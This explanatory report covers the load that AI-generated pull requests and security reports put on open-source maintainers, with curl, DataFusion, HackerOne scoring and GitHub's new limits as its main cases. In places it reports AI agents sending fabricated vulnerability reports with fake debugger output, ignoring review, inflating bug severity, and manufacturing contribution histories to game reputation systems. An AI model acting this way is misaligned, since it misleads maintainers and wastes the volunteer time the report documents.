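Many projects save time by refusing patches without saying why. This seems fair when the contributor hasn't read the patch, but honest beginners get no explanation either. Some of the practitioners who answered Rahman and colleagues now use a short standard reply that asks for tests, the relevant issue and confirmation that the contributor understands the change. One of them gave a hypothetical example of the imbalance in effort: "If it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

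A refusal can also start an argument, as Shambaugh's refusal of MJ Rathbun's patch did.

If the maintainer accepts the change, the contributor may never return. The project then has to fix bugs in the new code, keep it working as the rest of the codebase develops, and explain it to the next person who wants to edit it. Reviewers seem aware of this. Rahman and colleagues report that unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29% of respondents when the work was AI-written and 15% when a person wrote it.

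DataFusion had trouble handling subqueries, which are database queries nested inside other queries. Contributors sent patches that each added a special case for some new kind of query. According to Lamb, each patch introduced several bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers eventually stopped taking such patches and began work on a design that would handle the general case. Each contributor could reasonably claim to have made a query work, and each merge would have looked good on a profile, but together the patches left the project with more to repair.

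Lamb now rechecks pull requests that others have already approved, because some maintainers appear to approve a change when a coding agent has reviewed it favourably. Relying on the agent saves those maintainers time but gives Lamb more to review.

### Delayed work, lost mentoring and burnout

Reviewing unwanted patches takes maintainers' time away from other contributors. Lamb often takes weeks to reply to established DataFusion contributors, who had nothing to do with the surge of new pull requests. Two larger projects, one to choose a better order for combining tables and the other to avoid reading unnecessary data from files, have also progressed more slowly than he would like. He admits that his habit of starting too many things at once is partly to blame, and there is no good way to tell how much of the delay the new pull requests caused.

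Lamb has also stopped giving newcomers priority. The project used to need more programmers, but code is no longer scarce, and he thinks beginners can now learn more from AI tools than from overworked maintainers. That may be true of programming in general, but it is less obviously true of how a particular project makes decisions, which a future maintainer needs to learn.

Lamb now favours previous contributors, people who use the software, work that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record in other projects. He recognises that newcomers need a record to get a review and need reviews to build a record. These preferences also make a public record more useful to anyone willing to have an agent manufacture one.

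Other reviewers say they care less about such records. Rahman and colleagues asked what made an AI-written pull request from a newcomer credible. A professional response to the first feedback was highly influential for 82% of respondents, evidence of testing for 81%, and an active GitHub profile for only 23%. If reviewers behave as they say, a contributor who answers questions well has a better chance than one with a full contribution graph, at least once a reviewer starts reading the pull request.

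The tone of reviews has changed as well. Of the 195 people who gave Rahman and colleagues a substantial answer about communication, 28% described reviews of AI-written work as blunter, more like a checklist or less concerned with teaching. Several said they still wanted to help newcomers, but only after seeing some sign of effort. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in actual review conversations, where reviewers opened with a question about the purpose or design of a change in 31% of those about human-written code and 17% of those about agents' code. Reviewers have less reason to ask such questions if nobody will learn from them. A beginner who uses an agent but wants to learn risks being treated like someone who doesn't want to.

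The evidence on burnout comes from a survey by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports that burnout was maintainers' top concern in projects with more than 50 contributors. In smaller projects, the top concern was still code quality, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). The survey's 234 respondents included contributors as well as maintainers. The results show what respondents worry about, but not how many have burned out or whether AI was the cause, and maintainers were already tired before coding agents existed.

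The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of the maintainers surveyed had received more contributions since generative AI became common, rising to 69% in large projects. They estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, or 31% in large projects. This implies far more slop than the few hundred pull requests a month that Raskin and colleagues found. That count was a lower bound, and the maintainers' estimate could easily be too high, because people remember the submissions that annoyed them.

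In the same survey, people who use AI said that it cut the time they spend on reviews by more than 40%, and three in four maintainers use it to help vet contributions, as Zorz reports. If a review takes 40% less time, a maintainer can handle two thirds more reviews in the same number of hours, but with any more than that, the total time exceeds what it was before. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* points out that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check any part of each one. The savings are also users' own estimates, and about one in five developers said that AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Mentoring may not get any quicker either, since more respondents thought that new contributors now need extra help than thought they need less.

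### How many minutes an unwanted submission takes

None of this research measured how many minutes a maintainer spends on an unwanted pull request. Researchers did measure the number of open pull requests, the comments in a conversation and the wait for a test to start. Figures for the share of submissions that are slop, the growth in survey respondents' workload and the time AI saves them all rely on memory. Evidence of lost mentoring and delays to other work comes mainly from people's accounts.

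The time between opening and closing a pull request is easy to measure, but it is a poor substitute for the time spent reviewing it. A typical flagged pull request stayed open for about six hours, and the maintainer was probably doing something else for most of that time. The benchmark experiment used a more direct measure, a question on the review form about how long each review had taken, but the write-up doesn't give the maintainers' answers. Even those times would have been for paid reviewers who had agreed to read the patches.

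A useful measurement would record the time maintainers spend on sorting, reading, testing, replying and any later repairs, along with whether the project had wanted the change. An average alone could mislead, because reviews vary so much in length. Even so, the missing figure matters a lot in practice. If a project receives 100 unwanted pull requests a month, at two minutes each they take its maintainers a little over three hours, but at half an hour each they take 50 hours, which is more than a week of full-time work.

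## Vulnerability reports sent for money, rank or credit

A report of a security flaw can take far longer to deal with than an unwanted patch. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the foundation OpenSSF, estimated two to eight hours per report. Maintainers who close a stranger's patch unread lose at most an improvement, but ignoring a security report may leave a hole that criminals can use against everyone who runs the software.

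Robinson estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and said some now get hundreds at once. Axios partly blames OpenClaw, which lets almost anyone set up an agent that looks for flaws and sends the reports itself. Many senders can't answer questions about what they have found, which Robinson sees as one sign that agents are sending the reports, but the same is true of a person who copies a chatbot's answer.

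### What a bounty platform pays

Bug bounty programmes pay people who report security flaws. HackerOne runs them for many companies and projects. A researcher sends a private report, and the organisation that receives it decides whether it is valid and what it is worth. The researcher may also get credit in a public advisory, usually with an entry in CVE, the international catalogue of known security flaws.

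HackerOne keeps a points score for each researcher as well. HackerOne's *Reputation* and HackerOne's *Report States* set out how each outcome changes the score.

| How the organisation closes the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Resolved: a real flaw, now fixed | +7 |
| Duplicate of a valid report that is not yet public | Up to +2 |
| Informative: true, but no action needed | 0 |
| Not applicable: no reproducible security problem | −5 |
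| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how large it is by that programme's standards. New accounts start with 100 points, and the score can't go below zero. Researchers with high scores get invitations to private bounties. When a researcher's score drops, HackerOne limits how many reports they can send.

A valid report with the smallest bounty earns 17 points and each "not applicable" report loses 5, so guessing loses points overall if fewer than about 23% of the guesses are right. But many failed reports carry no penalty. An organisation may close a weak report as "informative", and senders can withdraw a report without losing points until somebody has validated it. HackerOne later added a second score, Signal, which is the average number of points per report and should expose people who send a lot of bad ones. Signal leaves out duplicates and withdrawn reports,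 according to HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*.

Someone who only wants money has even less reason to be careful. If the smallest bounty is $500 and each attempt costs $0.50 (the hypothetical price used earlier), the sender breaks even if one report in 1,000 is valid.

Since September 2025, HackerOne has also given milestone points that count towards badges, security software and gifts. A critical flaw earns 50 points, a low-severity one earns 3, and each of the first five duplicates of a flaw earns 2, according to HackerOne's *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*. The published scale has no deductions. On the rival platform HackenProof, a duplicate earns 5 points and even an "informative" report earns 2, according to its *Points Guide*. Awarding points for duplicates is fair to someone who spent a week on a flaw and reported it second. It makes less sense when a dozen people have run similar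 AI models over the same code, because another report takes time to read and adds nothing.

Checking vulnerability reports can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents each. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, or about $36 each. The half hour looks like an assumption, and the software was a company's own, but even two-minute checks would have cost far more than the scan.

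### XBOW's place at the top of the ranking

In June 2025 an automated system took first place in HackerOne's US ranking. The start-up XBOW built it for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. By August it had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025).

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* puts the number of reports at nearly 1,060 and gives these outcomes:

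| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (accepted as valid, but not resolved) | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or still under review | 158 |

XBOW also claims that the organisations confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. The organisations had reached a decision on 886 reports and accepted 433 (49%). XBOW gives severity ratings for 885 reports from the previous 90 days. That is more than the accepted and undecided reports combined, so the ratings must include some reports that the organisations did not accept.

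The rejected reports weren't all mistakes. A duplicate can describe a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and XBOW explains that many of the "informative" reports concerned kinds of flaw that the receiving organisation had chosen to exclude. Somebody still had to read the rejected reports, yet under HackerOne's current rules they would hardly have affected the system's score. The 433 accepted reports would earn up to 3,031 points before any bounties. The 209 informative ones would lose no points, and the 36 "not applicable" ones would lose at most 180, probably much less because XBOW's staff withdrew most of them.

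XBOW calls the system fully autonomous, but its security team reviewed every finding before sending it, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The ranking therefore reflects both the software and human review. One programme that didn't allow automatic scanners still removed XBOW.

XBOW announced its place in the US ranking on the same day as $75 million in new funding, and the headline of the funding announcement mentioned "the Top Hacker in the US". The investors had presumably already agreed to the deal, so the rank may not have persuaded them, but the company thought it worth advertising. Waisman wrote that the leaderboard was never the goal in itself. XBOW stopped concentrating on it that August, having shown what it wanted to show.

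### Made-up reports at curl

The organisations that heard from XBOW had invited reports, and many were companies with paid staff. The curl project also invited reports, but it had only a small team to read them. curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it is installed as many as 30 billion times in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its bug bounty began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Payments ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), a report on a talk Stenberg gave that February.

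At curl, the confirmed-vulnerability rate, which is the share of security reports that describe a real security flaw, used to be above 15%. In 2025 it fell below 5%, while the number of reports more than doubled. By September the project was getting three or four a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. A year at that pace would mean about 180 reports and at most nine real flaws. Seven maintainers shared the work, and several of them spent hours to days assessing each report.

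One report from May 2025 shows why these reports took so long to dismiss. It described a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages, and included a demonstration and debugger output. The supposedly vulnerable function didn't exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Brockmeier quotes Stenberg as saying that he "wasted far too much time" on it. To disprove a detailed claim, a maintainer has to look for each thing it mentions, and the sender can use a language model to add as many details as they like.

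Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the sender had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people who sent AI-made reports, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed senders publicly, which helped somewhat but did not stop the reports.

He suspected that the bounty attracted people, and that they labelled every report critical hoping for the top payment. In its notice about ending the bounty, reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems in bad faith. Some senders may not have known that their reports were false. Stenberg said that many people sincerely believe ChatGPT will find a security flaw if they ask it to.

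### Payments stop and accurate reports arrive

curl stopped paying at the start of February 2026, and moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting system at the same time. On 4 February, Stenberg posted that the early data suggested ending the bounty "may not make much difference", as Brockmeier reports. Three weeks later he was more hopeful. The flow of reports had "dried out substantially", according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, though he wondered whether some of the senders just hadn't worked out where to send their reports.

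GitHub's system sent the full text of each confidential report by ordinary email, gave the maintainers no way to add private comments, and did not let them publish rejected reports or label reports as slop. So on 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without payments. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, noted that nobody who sent a report had questioned the lack of a reward.

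Reports then arrived faster than ever, and this time most of them were good. By mid-April one arrived every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, about twice the rate of 2025. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, slightly higher than before the slop began.

The change was larger in absolute terms. Three or four reports a week, with a 5% confirmation rate, come to about nine confirmed flaws a year. April's pace and confirmation rate would produce nearly 70. Reports that did not describe a security flaw also increased, from a little over three a week to about seven.

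It is harder to tell who or what was sending the reports. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. He based this on their language, length and detail, which can suggest that a model helped but can't show whether a person had read the result. He declined to call these reports slop because they were mostly correct.

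The maintainers found this harder to cope with than the slop. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on security reports. He usually works about 50 hours a week on curl but was now working more than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Halfway through the release cycle, the team already had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for publication, a record for the project.

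### Why a correct report still takes hours

A valid report takes a maintainer more work than a bogus one. Stenberg lists the steps: check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a detailed advisory, and discuss it all with the sender and the rest of the team. The fix is usually quick, but in his October slides he writes that the whole process takes hours to days per issue and that better reports take longer.

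People using similar tools also find the same flaws. In his guide for researchers, Stenberg warns that a project may already have seen their finding seven times. Each report may be accurate, but a maintainer has to understand it well enough to recognise it as a duplicate, and two long reports can describe the same flaw in different words.

AI-written reports are very long. Stenberg complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and often explains the same thing several times. He would like senders to begin with a short paragraph in their own words, partly to test whether they understand the flaw. Reports now often include a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Building one used to be complicated work for the sender, and an AI model can now do it with little effort on their part. But few reports include a fix, according to the slides.

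The most common problem is that senders report ordinary bugs as security flaws. About 43% of curl's reports earlier in 2026 were of this kind, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). These bugs are worth fixing, but the team has to drop other work to check whether they are security flaws. Another 15–16% of reports were confirmed flaws, which leaves roughly 40% that were neither. At April's pace that is three or four a week, about as many reports as curl had received altogether in September 2025. This estimate is rough because the shares come from different parts of the year, but it suggests that the quality of reports can improve a great deal without reducing the number that lead nowhere.

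*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes borderline findings that AI models produce by trying strange sequences of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Real applications might never use those sequences. The curl team considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and if curl refuses to list a real flaw, somebody else will. Once a flaw is listed, companies and other projects that use curl have to respond to it, even if it would never have harmed anyone.

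### A month without security reports

In June, curl announced that it would accept no security reports from 1 July until 3 August. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that anyone who found an emergency could wait or buy a support contract. The project still accepted ordinary issues and pull requests. The team also delayed its next release by two weeks to allow time for the reports it expected in August.

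Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relieved within days. They took holidays, reviewed waiting pull requests, and worked on neglected parts of the code. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. Paying customers got their usual service, and no company bought a contract because of the closure. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried, though they may not have noticed.

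The closure gave the team a rest but didn't reduce the number of undiscovered flaws. Other security teams that Stenberg belongs to stayed open, and reports to them hardly slowed. He expected a backlog in August, with more duplicates than usual.

There was also a risk to users. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw she had found with the company's new scanner. It could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high severity, only the third such rating since 2021. The maintainers thought a successful attack was unlikely because it depended on so many conditions, but they still brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release also fixed 21 other flaws. If Tong had sent the same report at the beginning of July, it would have waited a month.

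### Handling minor flaws in public

Stenberg set out to catch up on security reports one weekend in October, but about ten new ones arrived each day that weekend and over the following days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That was roughly eight times April's pace, though the figure covers only several days and is not an average for the month. Pull requests made with AI had also risen steeply, and curl lowered its limit on open pull requests per contributor.

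Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. HackerOne is now only for high and critical flaws, and for researchers who aren't sure of the severity. The rule covers nearly all reports, because over the previous few years the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

Secrecy normally gives a project time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Stenberg admits that attackers will now have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws and says he sees no way to avoid this, but anyone can now help to judge a report, improve a fix or write the advisory. He expects each report to take as much work as before but hopes that more people will share it. A researcher could also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because researchers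 almost never understate their findings.

curl's current policy also asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting in AI-written explanations. A maintainer marks each public report as awaiting assessment, then as low, medium or no security risk, and anyone may object.

### Forty-five findings in one email

Anthropic's OSS Scanner service scans important open-source projects for security flaws. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, applied to join at the end of October. On 5 November the project received an automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and 44 rated low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The team had not yet examined the bugs when Stenberg described the results two weeks later.

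| curl's assessment | Findings |
|---|---|
| Low-severity security flaw | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The code flagged as unsafe in the last finding was correct, and the proposed change would have introduced the flaw that the finding described.

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a security flaw in only five (11%). The 11% isn't directly comparable with April's 15–16%, because curl had since raised its standard for classifying a bug as a low-severity flaw. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

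curl had asked for this scan, so it is quite different from a stranger's unsolicited report. It still produced a lot of work. Stenberg posted the findings as separate issues over several days so that they wouldn't all reach the team at once. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often somebody had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs remained unfixed on 18 November. Most were theoretical problems that no user had ever met, and he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. He also thought that if Anthropic hadn't sent them, somebody else would probably have found and reported them separately.

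### Whether ending the payments worked

The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports, and within a few months the made-up ones had almost disappeared. Several other things changed at about the same time, so removing the reward may not fully explain the drop.

| Period | Payment | Where people reported | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% |
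| September 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3–4 a week | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer than before | Not published |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 8 a week | 15–16% |
| Late October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day, for several days | Not published |

After payments stopped, the flow of reports fell only in February, which was also the only period when people had to use GitHub. If money had been the main attraction, the number of reports should have stayed low after curl returned to HackerOne, but it doubled. The payments probably attracted some of the false reports, but they can't explain why so many people send accurate ones without being paid.

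Better AI models are the most likely reason for the improvement in quality, and Stenberg agrees. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, and most of those projects can't have stopped paying a bounty in February. At his talk that month, somebody from a project that had never had a bounty said its security reports had increased by 600%, so the project's own payments can't have caused the increase.

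curl also didn't remove every reward. A researcher whose report it accepts can still get credit in an advisory and an entry in CVE, and a security company can advertise what its tool found. How much this matters to the people who report flaws to curl is unknown. Many use pseudonyms, which suggests that at least some aren't building a CV under their own names, but a pseudonym can also have a reputation.

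curl publishes every report it has dealt with, including the rejected ones, so somebody could compare the accounts active before and after February. If the people who sent false reports left and different people arrived, that would fit the idea that money had attracted the first group. If the same people stayed and their reports improved, the tools would be the better explanation.

### The Linux kernel's security list

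The Linux kernel, the operating system core used on most servers and all Android phones, takes reports of security flaws through a private mailing list. It is among the projects in Stenberg's poll, so at least one person connected with it had noticed the same rise in the number and quality of reports. The kernel's security team doesn't pay for reports, although outside companies, including Google, have paid for ways of attacking the kernel. The kernel's case, like that of the project with the 600% increase, suggests that ending a project's own bounty won't stop the reports.

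There is much less evidence for the kernel than for curl. Stenberg calls his poll unscientific and gives no figures for the kernel. His October slides name three kernel flaws that received attention in spring 2026: Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. But these examples don't show how many reports the list receives, how many are correct or how long they take to assess.

### Other bounties in 2026

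The Internet Bug Bounty, funded by several large software companies, had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws found in open-source software. It stopped taking new submissions in 2026, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne, which runs the program, said AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The program had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them.

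curl gave up its bounty because too many reports were false, whereas this explanation would apply even if every report were true. When an AI model can find flaws cheaply, a bounty for finding them buys more of what projects already have too much of. Paying for tested fixes might be more useful, though a fix also has to pass review.

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had paid its bounties through this fund since 2016. It still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* makes clear that the project did not choose to stop paying. Node.js could be a cleaner test than curl of the effect of ending payment, because it did not also change where people send reports. Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its own bounty for open-source software, according to the trade publication InfoWorld,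 as quoted by Slashdot. Such a rule depends on people admitting that they used AI, and people who sent reports to curl soon stopped admitting it.

A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested keeping the bounty but charging for reports. Senders would pay $10 and get $20 back if the bug was real, so those who were right less than half the time would lose money. Based on curl's 2026 figures, the average sender would lose about $7 per report if only confirmed security flaws counted, and gain nearly $2 if ordinary bugs counted too. Counting only confirmed security flaws would discourage careless senders, but also careful beginners who had found something odd and weren't sure what it was.

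## What projects and hosting platforms do to limit the load

Maintainers have more ways to deal with unwanted pull requests than curl had to deal with unwanted security reports. They can limit how many a person may send, require more effort from the sender, give poor ones less attention, or make checking easier. Some begin by writing down what they will accept.

### Written rules on AI

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the 1,000 most-starred active projects on GitHub for policies on contributors' use of AI and found them in 118. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. About half required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a person to oversee the work.

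A few months later, a larger study, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), found policies in 245 of the top 2,000 projects, about the same proportion as in the first study. The researchers added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel. Of the 281 policies, 83% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code and 15% forbade it. The researchers see no early trend towards restriction, but the two studies are hard to compare because the first put projects that merely discouraged AI in its negative category, while the second counted only outright bans.

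The rules are new and still changing. Among 92 stand-alone policy files in the top 10,000 projects, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of the 92.

Hora and colleagues also counted 188 mentions of measures against slop in the 281 policies. Of these, 91 were about closing pull requests with little or no review, 39 about banning or blocking people, and 26 about refusing autonomous agents. Only three were about limiting the number of pull requests. The counts don't measure how often maintainers carry out these measures, and they leave out any limit that a project has set on GitHub without mentioning it in a policy.

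### Caps on open pull requests

In June 2026 GitHub introduced limits on how many pull requests an outside contributor may have open in a project at once. According to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), someone who reaches the limit can't open another until one is closed or merged. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that an agent opens for a user count towards that user's limit. Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

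DataFusion chose a limit of three open pull requests per contributor after a public discussion. MapServer, a program for publishing maps online, also chose three. Its maintainer Rouault explained in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access* (2026) that agents were sending pull requests he was unwilling to review. curl allows two. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, settled on seven because some of its regular contributors can't change the code directly and have several pull requests open at a time. In *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, the maintainer Evgeni apologised to anyone who hit the limit and asked them to send a note, with no justification needed.

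GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* includes three testimonials but no measurements. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT writes that the limit has made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew writes that it keeps outside work manageable for the project. OpenClaw, whose software runs many of these agents, had been building its own bots to fight spam and welcomed the help. At DataFusion, open pull requests were still increasing in December, though they might have increased faster without the limit.

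A cap works best against a few accounts that each open many pull requests. The account that opened 12 DataFusion pull requests in under three hours would have had to stop at three. But the 291 pull requests that Click's maintainers flagged as slop came from 256 accounts, so even a limit of one would have blocked at most 35 of them.

The cap also limits only how many pull requests an account can have open at once. Maintainers closed half of the flagged pull requests in Raskin's sample within about six hours. At that pace, an account with three slots could send 12 a day, and more if maintainers closed them faster. An operator can also use several accounts or spread the work over many projects, as Kai Gritun did. GitHub acknowledges that a limit within one project doesn't prevent an operator from spreading work across many, and it is exploring controls that work across projects.

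GitHub also plans to exempt some contributors automatically, perhaps based on the age of their account or an earlier merge in the same project. Maintainers would then not have to keep lists of exempt contributors by hand. But operators would have another reason to have their agents fix a typo first, since that one merge could lift the limit on everything the agent sent afterwards.

### Refusing all outside code

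By February 2026, GitHub also let projects restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off entirely. Some projects had already set limits of their own. In January, the drawing software project tldraw announced that it would automatically close outside pull requests. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026), a blog post by tldraw's founder, explains the decision. Ruiz does not object to AI-written code and uses coding agents himself. His team had merged some of the outside patches before he noticed that the contributors ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes and had dozens of pull requests in other projects.

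Ruiz argues that once a project understands a problem and agrees on a design, writing the code is the easy part. In the submission rule, the benefit to the project (b) was the value of the improvement. But if maintainers can get the same code from their own agent for a few dollars, an outsider's patch saves them only that much, and they still have to review it. Ruiz thinks the value of outside code is now "probably less than zero".

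The web browser project Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests in June and closed those already open. Like other maintainers, Kling (2026) wrote in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that a substantial patch is no longer good evidence of effort or good faith. One well-hidden flaw in a browser can expose its users to attack, so he wanted those who add code to be responsible for it. AI was only part of the reason for the change, since the project was also preparing its first alpha release and wanted a tighter process.

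A complete ban on outside pull requests is hard to evade, but people can still send the same work another way. Ladybird refuses to consider patches sent through issues, comments, email or forks. PocketBase, which turned off pull requests because of spam from language models, invites people to open an issue with a link to their fork. That may be better for someone with a useful fix, but an agent can post links as easily as it opens pull requests. GitHub is now developing limits on issues too.

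Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents published between October 2025 and October 2026 about alternatives to ordinary pull requests. Projects most often reported restricting who may submit. None of the documents measured whether any proposed mechanism improved review.

### Making a submission take more effort

Some projects require an issue before a pull request, so that people discuss a change before anyone writes it. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, requires the team's approval for significant changes, partly because people had sent thousand-line AI-written features that nobody had requested. GitHub is considering a setting that would block any pull request without a linked issue.

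Requiring a link to an issue would not filter out much on its own. Two thirds of the pull requests in Raskin's sample referred to an existing issue, and maintainers still called them slop. An agent can also write the issue it links to. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who described an AI-written issue about a nonsensical problem, followed by an AI-written pull request that deleted large blocks of code to "fix" it.

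At tldraw, the bad issues came from the maintainer, Ruiz, who would type a few words about a bug and have Claude Code turn them into a full report. Sometimes the report described a bug that didn't exist, and outside contributors' agents then sent patches for it. Years earlier, a vague note from Ruiz would have put off anyone who had to write the fix by hand. Now the report looked well researched, and the contributors didn't consider whether it made sense.

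Requiring a maintainer's approval is a stronger filter than requiring an issue, because somebody who knows the project has to agree the change is worth making. The maintainer still has to read the proposal, but reading a paragraph takes less time than reviewing a patch.

Projects could instead raise the cost in money by requiring a refundable deposit, similar to the charge a reader suggested for security reports. A contributor would get it back if the project merged the pull request. In the earlier invented example, each attempt costs the operator $0.50 and a merge is worth $20 to them, so they can profit even when the project accepts only 3% of their work. With a deposit of about $14, the operator would break even at 42.5% acceptance, the same rate at which the operator and the project together break even. Opening more accounts wouldn't help the operator, because every attempt would require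 another deposit.

Beginners would lose their deposits more often than experts, and $14 is a lot of money in some countries. A project that kept forfeited deposits would also profit from refusing good work. Returning the money for any honest attempt would be fairer, but somebody would have to judge which attempts were honest. Deposits are not among the 10 measures that Hora and colleagues identified or the 11 that Afroz and colleagues collected, so if any open-source project has tried one for pull requests, the practice is rare.

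### Deciding what deserves attention

Disclosure rules are meant to help maintainers decide how carefully to read a pull request. In the larger study, 48.8% of policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI, but the rules differ, and a contributor who follows one project's rule can easily break another's. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks for a line in the commit message naming the tool and model, but forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add by default. The Linux kernel recently stopped requiring model names, to avoid giving companies free advertising.

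Contributors can evade the disclosure rule by not mentioning AI, and only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests in Raskin's sample disclosed AI use from the start. The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, promise not to penalize AI use but reject pull requests if they suspect it was concealed. This gives contributors a reason to be honest, though a mistaken suspicion would lead the maintainers to reject an honest contributor's pull request.

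Other projects judge contributors by what they do after submitting. At DataFusion, Lamb uses a script to label "prolific authors" who are probably putting little effort into each pull request. He now closes their pull requests much sooner if they ignore review comments or reply with clearly unedited agent output. The Vitest testing project labels submissions that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. Both methods spare maintainers long discussions with unsupervised agents, but an agent that writes like a person can pass Vitest's check.

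A few projects address the agents directly. The contribution guide of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells unsupervised agents to leave and to record in their memory that they should not return. This takes the maintainers almost no effort, but it works only if the agent reads the guide and follows it over its operator's instructions.

Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Ghostty, released Vouch in February 2026, a tool that screens contributors rather than their patches. A project keeps a public text file listing the people its maintainers have vouched for or denounced. When somebody opens a pull request, a script looks up their name and can close it automatically if nobody has vouched for them. A maintainer can add a person to the list by writing "vouch" in a comment. According to the documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), the tool is experimental and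 each project chooses its own standard.

Projects can also use one another's lists. This helps honest contributors who move between projects, but an operator then needs approval from only the least careful project in the network. If one maintainer denounces someone unfairly, that could also count against them at projects they have never contributed to.

In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, the developer rosslazer announced a website that collects the public lists and gives every person a reputation score. A vouch from a project with many stars counts for more, although people can buy stars. Rosslazer planned to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically, which would give people a reason to collect vouches as well as merges.

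### Tests and AI reviewers

Maintainers can reduce the work of checking contributions by automating more of it. DataFusion shortened its wait for automated tests by running them in each contributor's fork, which uses the contributor's allowance of GitHub's computers instead of the project's. This shifts part of the burden back to the contributors who create it, though maintainers still have to read the code.

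Stricter tests can stop more broken patches before anyone reads them. But the benchmark experiment showed that maintainers may still reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* suggests also testing the tests, for example by adding small errors to the code to see whether the tests catch them.

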